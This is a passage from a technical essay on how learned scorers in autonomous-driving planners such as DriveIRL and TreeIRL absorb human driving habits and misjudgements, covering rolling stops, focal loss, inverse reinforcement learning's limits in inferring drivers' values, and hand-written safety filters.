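The difference appears only over many examples and depends on the scorer's input features. If early braking regularly coincides with something in those inputs, such as a falling time to collision, the scorer can learn when to expect it, and the loss on such scenes falls. A glance at a phone usually doesn't show up in the inputs, so the scorer cannot predict the late braking and can only give it a little more probability everywhere. Lapses therefore tend to average out, while skilled reactions to something in the inputs do not. However, if many drivers slip at the same place,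 such as one with a half-hidden sign, a scorer whose inputs identify the place can learn to brake late there.

### What choosing the top score does

Suppose that 70 percent of the recorded drivers roll through a particular kind of stop sign and 30 percent stop, that the scorer has one candidate for each, and that its inputs do not otherwise distinguish the two groups. A plain log-likelihood loss is lowest when the scorer's probabilities match the drivers' frequencies, 0.7 and 0.3. The rolling candidate then scores higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The planner picks the higher-scoring candidate each time, so it rolls through every such stop sign rather than 70 percent of them.

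A planner that takes the top score therefore always does what most drivers do, whether 51 percent of drivers roll or 99 percent do. This also removes faults that only a minority commit. If 1 percent of drivers miss the sign and drive straight through, that candidate scores about 4.6 points lower, and the planner never picks it.

Focal loss changes the size of these leads. In the first example, the scorer now has to find the probability $p$ for rolling that minimises

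$$-0.7\,(1-p)^2 \ln p \;-\; 0.3\,p^2 \ln(1-p)$$

The minimum is at about 0.58 instead of 0.70. The same calculation for the drivers who miss the sign gives the remaining figures.

| Recorded drivers | Loss | Probability of the commoner candidate | Its lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% roll, 30% stop | Plain | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 70% roll, 30% stop | Focal | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 99% brake, 1% miss the sign | Plain | 0.99 | 4.60 |
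| 99% brake, 1% miss the sign | Focal | 0.85 | 1.71 |

The order stays the same in both cases, and also with more candidates if the network is free to score each one separately. With focal loss, a planner that picks the top-ranked plan therefore still copies the habit and still avoids the lapse. But the probabilities no longer show how people drive, since a lapse that 1 percent of drivers commit gets a probability of 15 percent. A planner that chose at random according to these probabilities would make the mistake fifteen times as often as people do. A real network cannot fit every scene exactly, so the smaller gaps between candidates may also make it easier for some other inaccuracy to reverse a ranking.

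These calculations assume one rolling candidate and one stopping candidate, but a real planner may offer dozens of rolls at slightly different speeds. If the 70 percent of drivers who roll are spread evenly over seven candidates, each gets 10 percent. If the 30 percent who stop all match one candidate, stopping scores $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points, higher than each roll, even though most drivers roll. The opposite can happen if drivers who stop vary more than those who roll, for example in how long they wait. The planner follows the most common single candidate, which need not belong to the most common kind of behaviour. So the outcome can depend on how finely the generator spaces its candidates, which has nothing to do with drivers' values.

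The scorer's ranking depends on how common each action is among drivers in the same situation, which includes the car's recent motion. Some drivers are still travelling at 30 mph when they are 20 metres from the stop line. Braking at about 4.5 m/s² would stop them in time, but most of them have probably not noticed the sign. Only 1 percent of all drivers miss it, but they may be the majority in this situation, so a scorer trained on the recordings could rank driving straight through first. A planner with good perception would rarely get into this situation, but one that detects the sign late would get into it regularly and would then rely on the recorded behaviour of inattentive drivers.

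### Common and wrong, rare and right

The rolling stop is also an example in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, the chief executive and chief technology officer of Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems. They argue that systems that learn to maximise $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of the path $y$ that a human would take after the video $x$, favour what is "common & incorrect" over what is "rare & correct". Their examples are drivers who slow at a stop sign without stopping, drivers who cut into a queue, and reckless drivers. Mobileye has a commercial interest in this argument because its alternative uses explicit rules to separate correct behaviour from incorrect.

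The argument holds for the rolling stop, with one correction. Maximising the probability of the recorded paths gives each behaviour its actual share, so the preference for common behaviour arises only when the planner has to commit to one path and takes the most probable. Reckless drivers and queue-jumpers, the other two examples, are presumably a minority, so taking the most probable path removes their behaviour, except in situations that mostly reckless drivers get into. Mobileye's phrase is therefore accurate for habits but not for most lapses.

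Behaviour that is rare and right faces a further obstacle if the situation itself is rare. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, analyse a simple network that learns from one example at a time. In 90 percent of the examples it meets a common scene with two equally likely answers, and the rest are rare scenes with one fixed answer each. A rare scene with probability $p$ pushes the network the right way every time it occurs, so after $T$ examples its effect is proportional to $pT$. The common scenes push at random, because drivers in the same scene do different things. These pushes partly cancel, but they leave noise proportional to $\sqrt{T/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the input. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore about

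$$p\sqrt{Td}$$

The network can learn the rare scene only if this ratio reaches roughly 1, which takes at least about $1/(dp^2)$ examples. A scene ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat both answers in the common scene as correct, but the noise would be the same if one were illegal. Drivers' disagreement about whether to stop at an empty junction could therefore slow the scorer in learning what to do when a lorry sheds its load. Focal loss should help somewhat. In an evenly split scene where the scorer already predicts the split, the push from one example falls from 0.50 to 0.30, while in a rare scene where the right answer has a probability of 0.09, it rises from 0.91 to 1.11. That roughly doubles the rare scene's push relative to the noise, at least early in training. The analysis is theoretical and uses no driving data, so it is better evidence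 for the direction of the effect than for its size in a working planner.

### What the features let through

A scorer can learn a fault only if its inputs contain whatever the fault depends on. DriveIRL's scorer uses six features, which limit the human habits it can learn. Those features also affect how safely it drives. Removing the time to collision raised front collisions from 0.001 to 0.055, and removing the information about the road user ahead raised tailgating from 0.015 to 0.035.

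A scorer can easily learn to speed from human drivers. At every point along a candidate plan, it receives the difference between the car's speed and the limit, as a fraction of the limit, and a flag for whether the car is over the limit. For a plan at 33 mph in a 30 mph zone, the fraction is 0.1. If most recorded drivers on open roads go 10 percent over the limit, the scorer has the input it needs to learn to favor that speed and nothing faster.

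Rolling through stop signs is different because none of the DriveIRL scorer's six features describes a stop sign, a stop line or a traffic light. The scorer can't distinguish a slow roll across an empty junction from one along an empty road, apart from any clue in the car's motion over the past second. It therefore can't learn to respond to the sign, either by stopping or by rolling through, so some other part of the system has to handle stop lines. The calculation with 70 and 30 percent applies only to scorers that receive the stop line in some form.

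DriveIRL does not record what people look like, so its scorer cannot respond to race directly. The scorer's features also do not distinguish between cars, cyclists and pedestrians. A road user's type matters only indirectly, because the software predicts cars with a car-following model and assumes that pedestrians keep their current speed and direction.

A person waiting at the kerb has a speed of zero, so the software predicts that she will stay there. The time to collision therefore remains at its cap, and the scorer's inputs don't show that she is waiting. When a recorded driver stops to let her cross, the training data show braking with no apparent cause. The field experiments in Portland and Las Vegas measured whether drivers yield to people in this position. A scorer with these features cannot learn to yield less to a Black pedestrian waiting at the kerb than to a White one, but only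 because it cannot learn to yield to either before they start to walk.

Race could still influence the planner indirectly through location. If drivers yield less in some neighbourhoods, and the residents of those neighbourhoods differ by race, then a scorer that can recognise the neighbourhood can learn to yield less there, even without any data about the residents. DriveIRL's features include the speed limit, which is only a weak clue to location, and the car's recent positions, which are a clue only if the software expresses them in map coordinates rather than relative to the car. TreeIRL could learn the difference more easily, because its scene description includes the map, and lane widths and junction layouts vary between districts.

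Perception could also introduce bias indirectly, including a bias that no recorded driver had. Phan-Minh and colleagues used an offline system to label the road users in their recordings and treated its labels as correct. On the road, the planner depends on software that has to work in real time. If that software took longer to detect people in dark clothing or with darker skin, the car would brake later for them, even if its scorer had learned from unbiased drivers. Examining the scorer alone would not reveal this bias.

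Size can also matter if a planner's scorer receives the bounding boxes. A child has a smaller box than an adult, so the scorer could learn from the recordings to treat the two differently. More caution around children might be desirable, since a child is more likely to run into the road, but if the recorded drivers tend to overlook children, the scorer could learn to leave them less room.

### Several scores instead of one

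DriveIRL's single learned score has to cover safety, comfort and everything else drivers care about. Tesla's planner used several scores in 2022, according to a thread of posts quoted in CleanTechnica's *Similarities Between Tesla FSD And Cruise, Argo AI, & Waymo*. The planner had to choose a path every 50 milliseconds. It checked candidate paths for collisions and comfort, and a neural network trained on past interventions estimated how likely the human driver was to take over.

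This last score learns from what drivers object to rather than from how they drive, which changes the faults it can pick up. A driver who rolls through stop signs herself will probably not take over when the car does the same, so the score would penalise a rolling stop at an empty junction little or not at all. It might even penalise a full stop if impatient drivers tended to press the accelerator and the developers counted that as an intervention. But a driver who follows too closely may still be alarmed when a machine does it, so takeovers can reflect a stricter standard than people apply to their own driving.

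Tesla has since moved to an end-to-end design, in which one network turns camera images into driving. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, argued for this approach over modular systems. Such a network need not contain separate candidates or scores, but it still has to turn varied human behaviour into a single path. If it learned to minimise the average squared difference from the recorded speeds, it would aim for their mean. If 70 percent of drivers crossed the line at 5 mph and 30 percent stopped, the mean would be 3.5 mph, and the car would still roll through the stop sign, at a speed none of the recorded drivers chose.

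## Whether the score shows what drivers want or only what they do

A scorer that ranks the rolling stop first may correctly predict what most drivers would do at that sign. Developers who use inverse reinforcement learning hope that its scores also reflect what drivers value, such as time, comfort and safety. If they do, a developer could combine those values with better information than the driver had. A car that gives crashes as much weight as people do, but estimates the risk more accurately, could drive better than the people it learned from. If the score captures only what drivers do, the car also copies their misjudgements.

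### Many rewards fit the same driving

The simple stop-sign reward subtracts $p$ points for rolling through and 3 for the extra time a full stop takes. A driver who rolls through shows only that her $p$ is below 3, so it could be 2.9, zero, or −10 if she enjoys rolling. If she stops instead, her $p$ is above 3 but could be 4 or 4,000.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards for which an observed behaviour is optimal. Let $Q_R(s,a)$ be the total reward under $R$ from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then behaving as observed. The observed behaviour $\pi$ is optimal if, for every situation and every action,

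$$Q_R(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q_R(s, a)$$

Doubling every reward leaves these inequalities true. So does setting every reward to zero, because all actions then tie. The sum of two reward functions that satisfy the inequalities also satisfies them. Observed behaviour can therefore rule out some reward functions but can't narrow them down to one.

Real drivers are also inconsistent. If a driver sometimes stops and sometimes rolls in identical scenes, both choices are optimal only if $p$ is exactly 3, which is a strangely precise conclusion to draw from someone's inconsistency. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by dropping the assumption that people always choose the best path. They used the maximum-entropy model, the same assumption that turns scores into probabilities in DriveIRL and TreeIRL. The reward of a path $\zeta$ is a weighted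 sum $\theta^\top f_\zeta$ of its features, and training changes the weights in the direction

$$\tilde f - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

where $\tilde f$ is the drivers' average for each feature and the sum is the model's average. If the drivers make fewer left turns than the model predicts, training raises the cost of a left turn. It stops when the two averages agree.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on route choice rather than steering. They collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of each type of road and number of hard left turns. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403. On average, the predicted route included 78.8 percent of the driver's actual route by distance, compared with 72.4 percent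 for a model that chose the fastest route from road speeds.

That is a good result for prediction. The method also guarantees that once the averages agree, the learner does as well as the drivers "regardless of the actual reward weights the agent is attempting to optimize", provided the drivers' reward is some weighted sum of the chosen features. This is useful for imitation, but because the guarantee holds for any weights, matching the drivers is no evidence that the learner has found theirs. The learner also does only as well as the drivers by their own standard, even when they make mistakes.

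Ziebart and colleagues knew that people drive imperfectly, and the exponential model handles one kind of imperfection, in which people scatter around their best choice. But if most of the taxi drivers avoided a type of road because they wrongly believed it was slow, the fitted model would penalize that type of road just as it would if they knew it was fast and disliked it.

### A driver who misjudges the risk

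A small invented example shows how completely an error can pass for a preference. A driver on a motorway chooses a time gap $h$ to the car ahead. Each second of gap costs her $a$, for lost time and the irritation of other cars cutting in. A crash would do harm $C$, and its true probability falls as the gap grows:

$$p(h) = p_0\, e^{-h/b}$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability with no gap at all, and $b$ determines how quickly extra distance reduces it. She misjudges the probability by a factor $k$, so $k = 0.1$ means she thinks a crash is ten times less likely than it is. She therefore minimises

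$$J(h) = a h + k\,C\,p_0\, e^{-h/b}$$

At the minimum, one more second of gap costs as much as it saves in perceived risk. Setting the derivative to zero gives $a = \frac{k C p_0}{b} e^{-h/b}$, and solving for the gap gives

$$h^* = b \ln\!\left(\frac{k\,C\,p_0}{a\,b}\right)$$

as long as the fraction is greater than 1. If it isn't, she wants no gap.

Let $b$ be 0.5 seconds, and suppose she would keep a gap of 2.5 seconds if she judged accurately. With $k = 0.1$, the gap changes by $0.5 \ln 0.1 = -1.15$ seconds, so she follows at 1.35 seconds. Two other drivers would choose the same gap for different reasons. The table gives their values relative to those of an accurate driver.

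| Driver | Perceived risk ($k$) | Harm of a crash ($C$) | Cost of a longer gap ($a$) | Chosen gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges accurately | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.50 s |
| Underestimates the risk | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.35 s |
| Cares less about harm | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.35 s |
| In a great hurry | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.35 s |

Even a developer who knows $b$ and $p_0$ can infer only the combination $kC/a$ from the chosen gap. The maximum-entropy model also uses the spread of the gaps, which fixes $a$ and the product $kC$ separately if drivers' choices scatter as the model assumes. Neither the spread nor more recordings can separate $k$ from $C$, because the two always appear multiplied together. This is true for any curve $p(h)$, although the figure of 1.15 seconds depends on the exponential.

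A driver who underestimates the risk can't notice her error while driving, because the crash probability she perceives at her chosen gap is $ab/C$, which doesn't contain $k$. She feels as safe at 1.35 seconds as she would at 2.5 with accurate judgement, but her true chance of a crash is ten times higher.

For a scorer that only ranks gaps in the same kind of traffic, the explanation doesn't matter, since all three drivers teach it to follow at 1.35 seconds. It matters when a developer uses the learned reward somewhere else. Suppose the car has an accurate estimate of crash risk, and the developer multiplies it by the harm inferred from these drivers, mistaking $kC$ for $C$. On another road, where people judge the risk correctly, human drivers keep 2.5 seconds but the car keeps 1.35, so the learned reward makes it less safe than the drivers there. If the developer had known that $k$ was 0.1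 and divided it out, the car would have kept 2.5 seconds on both roads and been safer than the drivers on the first.

Showing all three drivers the true crash figures could distinguish the first from the other two. If they believed the figures, only the first would drop back. Recordings of ordinary driving don't include such an experiment.

### How much outside assumptions can settle

Armstrong and Mindermann took the same ambiguity to its limit in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward together with a way of turning rewards into actions, and both are unknown. The driver who rolls through the stop sign then fits at least four descriptions:

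- she weighs time, law and risk, and decides sensibly;
- she wants nothing in particular and follows a fixed routine;
- she wants only to do exactly what she did, and does it perfectly;
- she wants the opposite of everything in the first description, and always picks the option she likes least.

All four descriptions predict the same driving, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that picking the simplest doesn't help to choose between them. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. Adding a few lines to any program that reproduces the driver's behaviour gives the second or third description, so those two are never much longer than the simplest possible description. The first, sensible description may well be longer. The fourth reverses both what the sensible driver wants and how she chooses, which also takes only a few extra lines,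 so it is about as simple as the first.

The theorem is less of a problem for driving than it may appear, because nobody has to infer drivers' values from recordings alone. People say they don't want to crash, they buy insurance, and they are upset after a near miss. That is enough to rule out the fourth description, but not to distinguish a driver who underestimates the risk tenfold from one who cares a tenth as much about crashing, since both sound normal and would say they want to avoid a crash. The second description is plausible too, because a driver who has rolled through the same sign for ten years may now do so without weighing anything. Common sense therefore supplies only the easy part of the outside information that the theorem shows is needed.

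Even unlimited data would not be enough to separate what a driver wants from what she does. Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, considers a learner with unlimited computing power and unlimited data on human behaviour. It could predict perfectly what a driver would do in any scene, and if it acted on those predictions, it would drive exactly as well as she does. To drive better, it needs an account of which of her choices are mistakes. Treating mistakes as random noise provides such an account, but it is wrong for any mistake that she makes consistently.

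In the time-gap example, unlimited data would help somewhat because it would include what the driver does after seeing the true crash figures, which no dataset of ordinary trips contains. But somebody would still have to decide that her gap after seeing the figures expresses what she wants better than her gap before. That seems reasonable if the figures were presented neutrally, and much less so if they came with photographs of wrecked cars. I read Christiano's argument as showing that this decision can't be avoided, but in the driving case I think people might at least agree on it.

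Steinhardt and Evans (2017) argue in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that machine learning is good at predicting things that appear in the data, but that good predictions do not guarantee correct values for hidden quantities such as a driver's reward. They also worry about short recordings. Suppose a driver stays behind a slow lorry because her exit is two minutes away. In a ten-second scene, like those used for DriveIRL, she seems not to mind driving slowly. A scorer that learned this could predict the next few seconds well and still be wrong about what she wants.

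### When a wrong model of drivers does little harm

Every model of human choice is wrong to some degree, so the practical question is how much error a given mistake causes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives exact conditions under which several standard models are safe to use, including Boltzmann rationality, which applies the exponential assumption to each action. If a developer needs only a reward whose best behaviour is right, Boltzmann rationality is safe if, in every situation, people choose the truly best action more often than any other. How they distribute their mistakes over the other actions does not matter.

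Most lapses meet this condition, because most drivers still brake for a stop sign that a few miss. The driver who underestimates crash risk does not meet it, because she usually follows at 1.35 seconds but the best gap by her own values is 2.5 seconds. The rolling stop meets the condition if drivers would still choose to roll after properly considering the risk, and otherwise fails it.

The follow-up paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), examines how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward is off by more than a chosen amount. It reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that very mild departures can cause very large errors.

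Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They agree that one could construct a small bias that makes the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, they show that the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. A better model of drivers then reliably gives a better reward. They checked the theory on control tasks with simulated and human data.

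The time-gap example shows how both conclusions can be right. A developer who assumes that drivers judge risk accurately infers a harm of $kC$ instead of $C$. If drivers underestimate the risk by 10 percent, the inferred harm is 10 percent too low and the gap shrinks by only 0.05 seconds. The error in the harm is proportional to the misjudgement, as in the hopeful case. It looks worse when compared with the error in the gap, because the inferred harm depends exponentially on the gap. A model that is wrong about drivers' gaps by 0.1 seconds gets the harm wrong by about 22 percent, and one that is wrong by 1 second gets it wrong by a factor of more than seven. How much drivers misjudge the risk therefore matters more to a developer than whether they do, and driving recordings don't contain that information.

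Irrational behaviour can even make it easier to infer what people want. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases and told the learner which bias each person had. Some biases made the reward harder to infer, but others made it easier. The formula for the time gap suggests one way this could happen. In a crawling queue, where a bump does little harm, drivers who judge the risk accurately might all close up completely, so their behaviour would reveal nothing about how much they mind a bump. Drivers known to overestimate the risk tenfold would leave different gaps depending on how much each minds a bump.

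This only works if the learner knows the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the learner assume Boltzmann rationality instead, performance fell far more than it varied between biases, both in random test problems and in a simulated car. In one of their examples, a person moving through a grid looks at most four steps ahead. She heads for a nearby reward because she can't see the better one further away, and the learner infers that she values the two about equally. A driver who looks only two seconds ahead and so brakes hard at every queue would mislead a scorer in the same way, by seeming not to mind hard braking.

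In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether a learner could work out the bias from the data. They trained a neural network to imitate the way a simulated person plans, then used it to infer the person's reward. The method needed either some tasks with known rewards or the assumption that the person was close to optimal. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned less well than an exact algorithm, and that loss outweighed the gain. A developer of driving software would also have to find tasks in which drivers' rewards are known, and it's hard to think of many.

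A narrower approach is to model one known cause of error. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model people who plan a little way ahead, act, and plan again. Their method can infer a goal even from a failed attempt. If a driver starts to change lanes, finds the gap closing and moves back, the method can still infer that she wanted the other lane. It would not help with the driver who follows at 1.35 seconds, because he plans well but misjudges the risk.

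### The options a driver had

A scorer learns by comparing the driver's path with candidate paths she supposedly rejected. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when the learner is wrong about which options the person had. Some of these errors do no harm on average, but others lead the learner to infer the opposite of the truth.

Heavy traffic could easily produce the harmful kind. Suppose a driver wants as much space as possible, but other cars fill any gap longer than 1.5 seconds. She can choose a gap of 1 to 1.5 seconds, and she takes the longest. The software assumes that the other cars would have stayed in their lanes, so it generates candidates with gaps from 1.5 to 3 seconds, which makes hers look like the shortest available. The scorer learns that she likes following closely, although she left as much space as she could. On the Las Vegas Strip,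 where DriveIRL's drivers faced frequent cut-ins, some of the close-following scenes may have had this effect. Better candidates would help, and so would better predictions of what other drivers do when a gap opens.

### Rewards fitted to highway traffic

Driving studies usually choose a few understandable features, fit their weights and interpret the weights as preferences. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this with NGSIM, a public dataset of vehicles filmed on a highway. They used 15 minutes of morning traffic on a 640-metre stretch of US 101. For each scene, they generated about 30 five-second candidate trajectories with different final speeds and lanes, and fitted a maximum-entropy model.

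The reward covers speed, acceleration, jerk, the risk of hitting the vehicle ahead, the risk from the vehicle behind, collisions, and how hard other vehicles would have to brake. The front risk is $e^{-h}$, where $h$ is the time gap. This is the worked example's curve with $b$ equal to one second, so the fitted weight on front risk corresponds to $k\,C\,p_0$. Huang and colleagues interpret this weight as the driver's preference. They also assume that drivers accurately anticipate how others will react to them, which in effect sets part of $k$ to 1 in advance.

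Huang and colleagues fixed the collision weight at −10 because this predicted the drivers' behaviour better than learning the weight from it did. The formula for the weights suggests why learning this one is awkward. If no recorded driver crashes but some candidates do, every training step pushes the collision weight further down. Only the method's penalty on large weights stops the fall, so the final value depends more on that penalty than on the drivers. The recordings show that people strongly prefer not to crash, but they do not show how strongly, and a planner needs that number to weigh a small chance of a crash against saving a few seconds.

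To test the fitted rewards, Huang and colleagues took the three highest-scoring candidates and measured the distance between the driver's actual position after five seconds and the closest candidate's endpoint. They compared a separate reward for each of 100 drivers with one general reward fitted to 20 drivers and with two simpler models.

| Model | Average error after 5 s |
|---|---|
| Separate reward for each driver | 2.07 m |
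| One general reward | 2.68 m |
| Hand-written rules for following and changing lanes | 4.50 m |
| Constant speed | 4.99 m |

The gap between the rewards and the simpler models comes partly from scoring, because the rewards got three attempts and the simpler models got one. The advantage of separate rewards may also be overstated. Huang and colleagues cut each driver's 50 to 70 seconds on camera into 50 five-second pieces, which must overlap heavily because they add up to 250 seconds. They then picked 35 pieces at random for training and 15 for testing, so most test pieces probably shared several seconds of the same traffic with a training piece.

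Even a perfect score on this test would not show that the weights are preferences. Without the feature for other vehicles' braking, the general reward's error rose from 2.68 to 3.41 metres, and Huang and colleagues conclude that courtesy matters in human driving. But a driver who doesn't care about others at all would also avoid pulling out in front of a fast car, because it might hit her. The feature predicts behaviour whether drivers are courteous or only protecting themselves. A car that learned courtesy from it would behave well around vehicles that could damage it, but there is no particular reason to expect the same around a cyclist. Huang and colleagues also say further research is needed on whether their reward would work in ordinary reinforcement learning, where it would have to direct a car instead of ranking prepared candidates.

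Differences between drivers are also a problem for any general reward. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference* that a single cost function can't represent the variety in a dataset, and they learn a distribution of cost functions instead. Suppose half the drivers follow at 1 second and half at 2.5 seconds. A reward with the form of the worked example can have only one peak, so fitting it to both groups would probably put the peak between them, at a gap that few drivers chose. A flexible scorer could learn both peaks and then favor the higher one, which would reflect only one group's behavior.

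Fitted rewards can also fail at prediction. In *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022) compared an IRL driver model with natural human driving and found that the model's behaviour was inconsistent with people's. They recommend this comparison before a car relies on such a model, since a controller acting on false predictions could be unsafe. The comparison is a sensible minimum, but the reward in a model that passes could still encode a misjudgement as a preference.

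### What people want as passengers

Letting drivers ride in a car that drives as they do is a more direct way to compare what they do with what they want. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, recorded 15 students in a driving simulator. In a second session, the students were passengers while the car drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. They didn't know that one of the styles was theirs, and the researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that they wouldn't recognise it.

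Each style had a defensiveness score, which combined measures such as distance to other cars, speed in turns and how early the car braked. On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own ($p = 0.012$). On each task, between 80 and 93 percent preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but between 46 and 67 percent misidentified their own style. The style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the one they thought was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style.

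If this holds generally, a scorer that copied each owner perfectly would give many of them a car that drives more aggressively than they want. But the evidence is thin. Fifteen students, mostly aged 18 to 24, are not typical drivers, and a simulator that doesn't move gives a poor sense of speed and braking. The main test also seems to treat each student's ratings on four tasks as coming from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks. On one of the others, in which a slowing car forced a lane change, the students had driven more defensively than the style they chose. One student, shown a recording of their own driving, complained that the car left more room than they would have.

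The result also doesn't show that the students drove worse than they meant to. A passenger can't brake, so the same gap may feel more dangerous to her than to a driver, and she can look at her phone, so a slower trip bothers her less. In the worked example, the first difference raises $k$ and the second lowers $a$, and both lengthen the gap she wants without changing how much she minds a crash. This hardly matters to the developer of a driverless car, because everyone in it is a passenger, and their preferences as passengers are what count for comfort. Those preferences count for less on safety, because pedestrians and other drivers, who weren't asked, bear part of the risk.

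Developers can also ask people to choose between paths instead of recording how they drive. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, built a system that shows a person pairs of simulated drives and learns a reward from the answers. It designs each pair to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, and in a simulated driving task it reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not select questions this way. Comparisons can reveal a preference for a style the person never demonstrates, and the students in the simulator seem to have had such a preference. But someone who thinks a crash is a tenth as likely as it is will probably also accept a gap of 1.35 seconds when she sees it on a screen. Asking her therefore removes the difference between how she drives and how she wants to be driven, but it doesn't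 correct her misjudgement of the risk.

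## Safety rules placed before the scorer, and how such planners performed

A developer who doesn't trust drivers' judgement of risk can calculate a safe gap from stopping distances and reject any plan that leaves a shorter one. DriveIRL's optional safety filter does this. TreeIRL generates its candidate plans with a search guided by a hand-written reward, so dangerous ones seldom reach the scorer.

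### DriveIRL's safety filter

Phan-Minh and colleagues put every candidate through an imagined emergency:

1. The car follows the candidate for one second.
2. It then brakes along the same path at 2.5 m/s², with the braking building up at no more than 3.5 m/s³.
3. Every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s².
4. If the distance to the vehicle ahead ever falls below 1.5 metres, the filter removes the candidate.

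The car makes a new plan before the second is over. If it only follows candidates that pass, it should always have a safe stop available, as long as other vehicles behave as assumed.

*Safety Filter for Machine Learning Planners* (Tomov, Wolff and Omari, 2023), a patent application, describes one version of the filter that checks the distance at twelve moments over six seconds and considers only the vehicle directly ahead. The filter can also run after the scorer, working down the ranking until a candidate passes. The car then makes the same choice as if the filter had run first, as long as the scorer rates each candidate separately.

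How large a gap does this rule demand? Suppose both cars are travelling at speed $v$ (in m/s), the candidate keeps that speed, and the car ahead starts braking at once. The candidate passes if the gap in metres is at least about

$$d = 1.5 + 1.36\,v + \frac{v^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2.5} - \frac{1}{3.5}\right)$$

The 1.36 is the one second before braking plus the time lost while the braking builds up. The gap has to be about 10 metres at 5 m/s and about 21 metres at 10 m/s, or close to two seconds in both cases. The invented driver who follows at 1.35 seconds would fail this test, as would steady driving at under 1.7 seconds, the threshold for DriveIRL's "close" tag. The filter removes such candidates however highly the scorer would have rated them.

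The rule can also force abrupt braking. If another car pulls in 10 metres ahead and both cars are travelling at 10 m/s, only candidate plans that brake at about 1.8 m/s² or more will pass. Many human drivers would probably ease off the accelerator and let the gap grow over several seconds.

The filter's protection depends on its assumptions. A car that hits something stops in much less distance than one braking at 3.5 m/s². The filter also assumes that other vehicles brake rather than change lanes, so it does not account for cut-ins. It has no rules for speed limits, stop lines, traffic lights or pedestrians waiting at the kerb.

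### Tree search as a source of candidates

TreeIRL plans eight seconds ahead in sixteen steps. At each step the car can change its acceleration at one of five rates, from −2 to 2 m/s³, which gives $5^{16}$, or about 150 billion, possible sequences. That is too many to evaluate individually, so Tomov and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising sequences more thoroughly than others.

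In each round of the search, the software starts from the car's present state and moves down the tree of possible actions, favouring those with a high average reward so far, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. When it reaches an untried action, it fills in the rest of the eight seconds with a simple car-following formula, adds up the reward and updates the averages along its path. After 400 rounds, it takes 100 sequences, starting with the most-visited branches, and passes them to the scorer. This takes about 10 milliseconds. A version that used a trained network instead of the formula took up to 0.9 seconds, far too long for a car that replans ten times a second.

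The reward that guides the search is hand-written. Its main costs at each step are:

- 0.05 times the square of the jerk, and 0.2 times the square of the acceleration;
- 0.1 for each m/s of difference from the speed limit, with a bonus of 0.2 for being within 0.5 m/s of it;
- 10 times the square of the closing speed, for running into the road user ahead;
- 10 times the square of the car's speed, for passing a red or yellow light at which it could have stopped;
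- 10 times the square of the shortfall, if the gap ahead is under 2 metres.

Smaller terms discourage stopping too far back. Tomov and colleagues write that the search chooses the broad behaviour, such as slowing down, and the scorer picks the most human-like way of doing it. This gives human habits less influence, because the scorer mostly chooses between variations on a decision the search has already made.

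However, the search has no rule that removes poor options, although they get few visits and so seldom reach the scorer. It is also less strict about following distance than DriveIRL's filter. Its clearance penalty applies only within 2 metres, whatever the speed, so driving 5 metres behind another car at 15 m/s incurs no penalty unless the software predicts a collision. The software bases that prediction on the most likely movement of the car ahead, which is rarely an emergency stop. The car-following formula keeps a distance, but only in the part of the sequence that it fills in.

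| Human fault | DriveIRL's filter | TreeIRL's search |
|---|---|---|
| Following too closely | Removes it, for braking ahead of up to 3.5 m/s² | Penalises gaps under 2 m and predicted collisions |
| Running a red light | Lets it pass | Penalises it |
| Rolling through a stop sign | Lets it pass | Lets it pass |
| Not yielding to a pedestrian at the kerb | Lets it pass | Lets it pass unless the software predicts that she will step out |
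| Speeding | Lets it pass | Penalises it exactly as much as driving too slowly |

### DriveIRL with and without its filter

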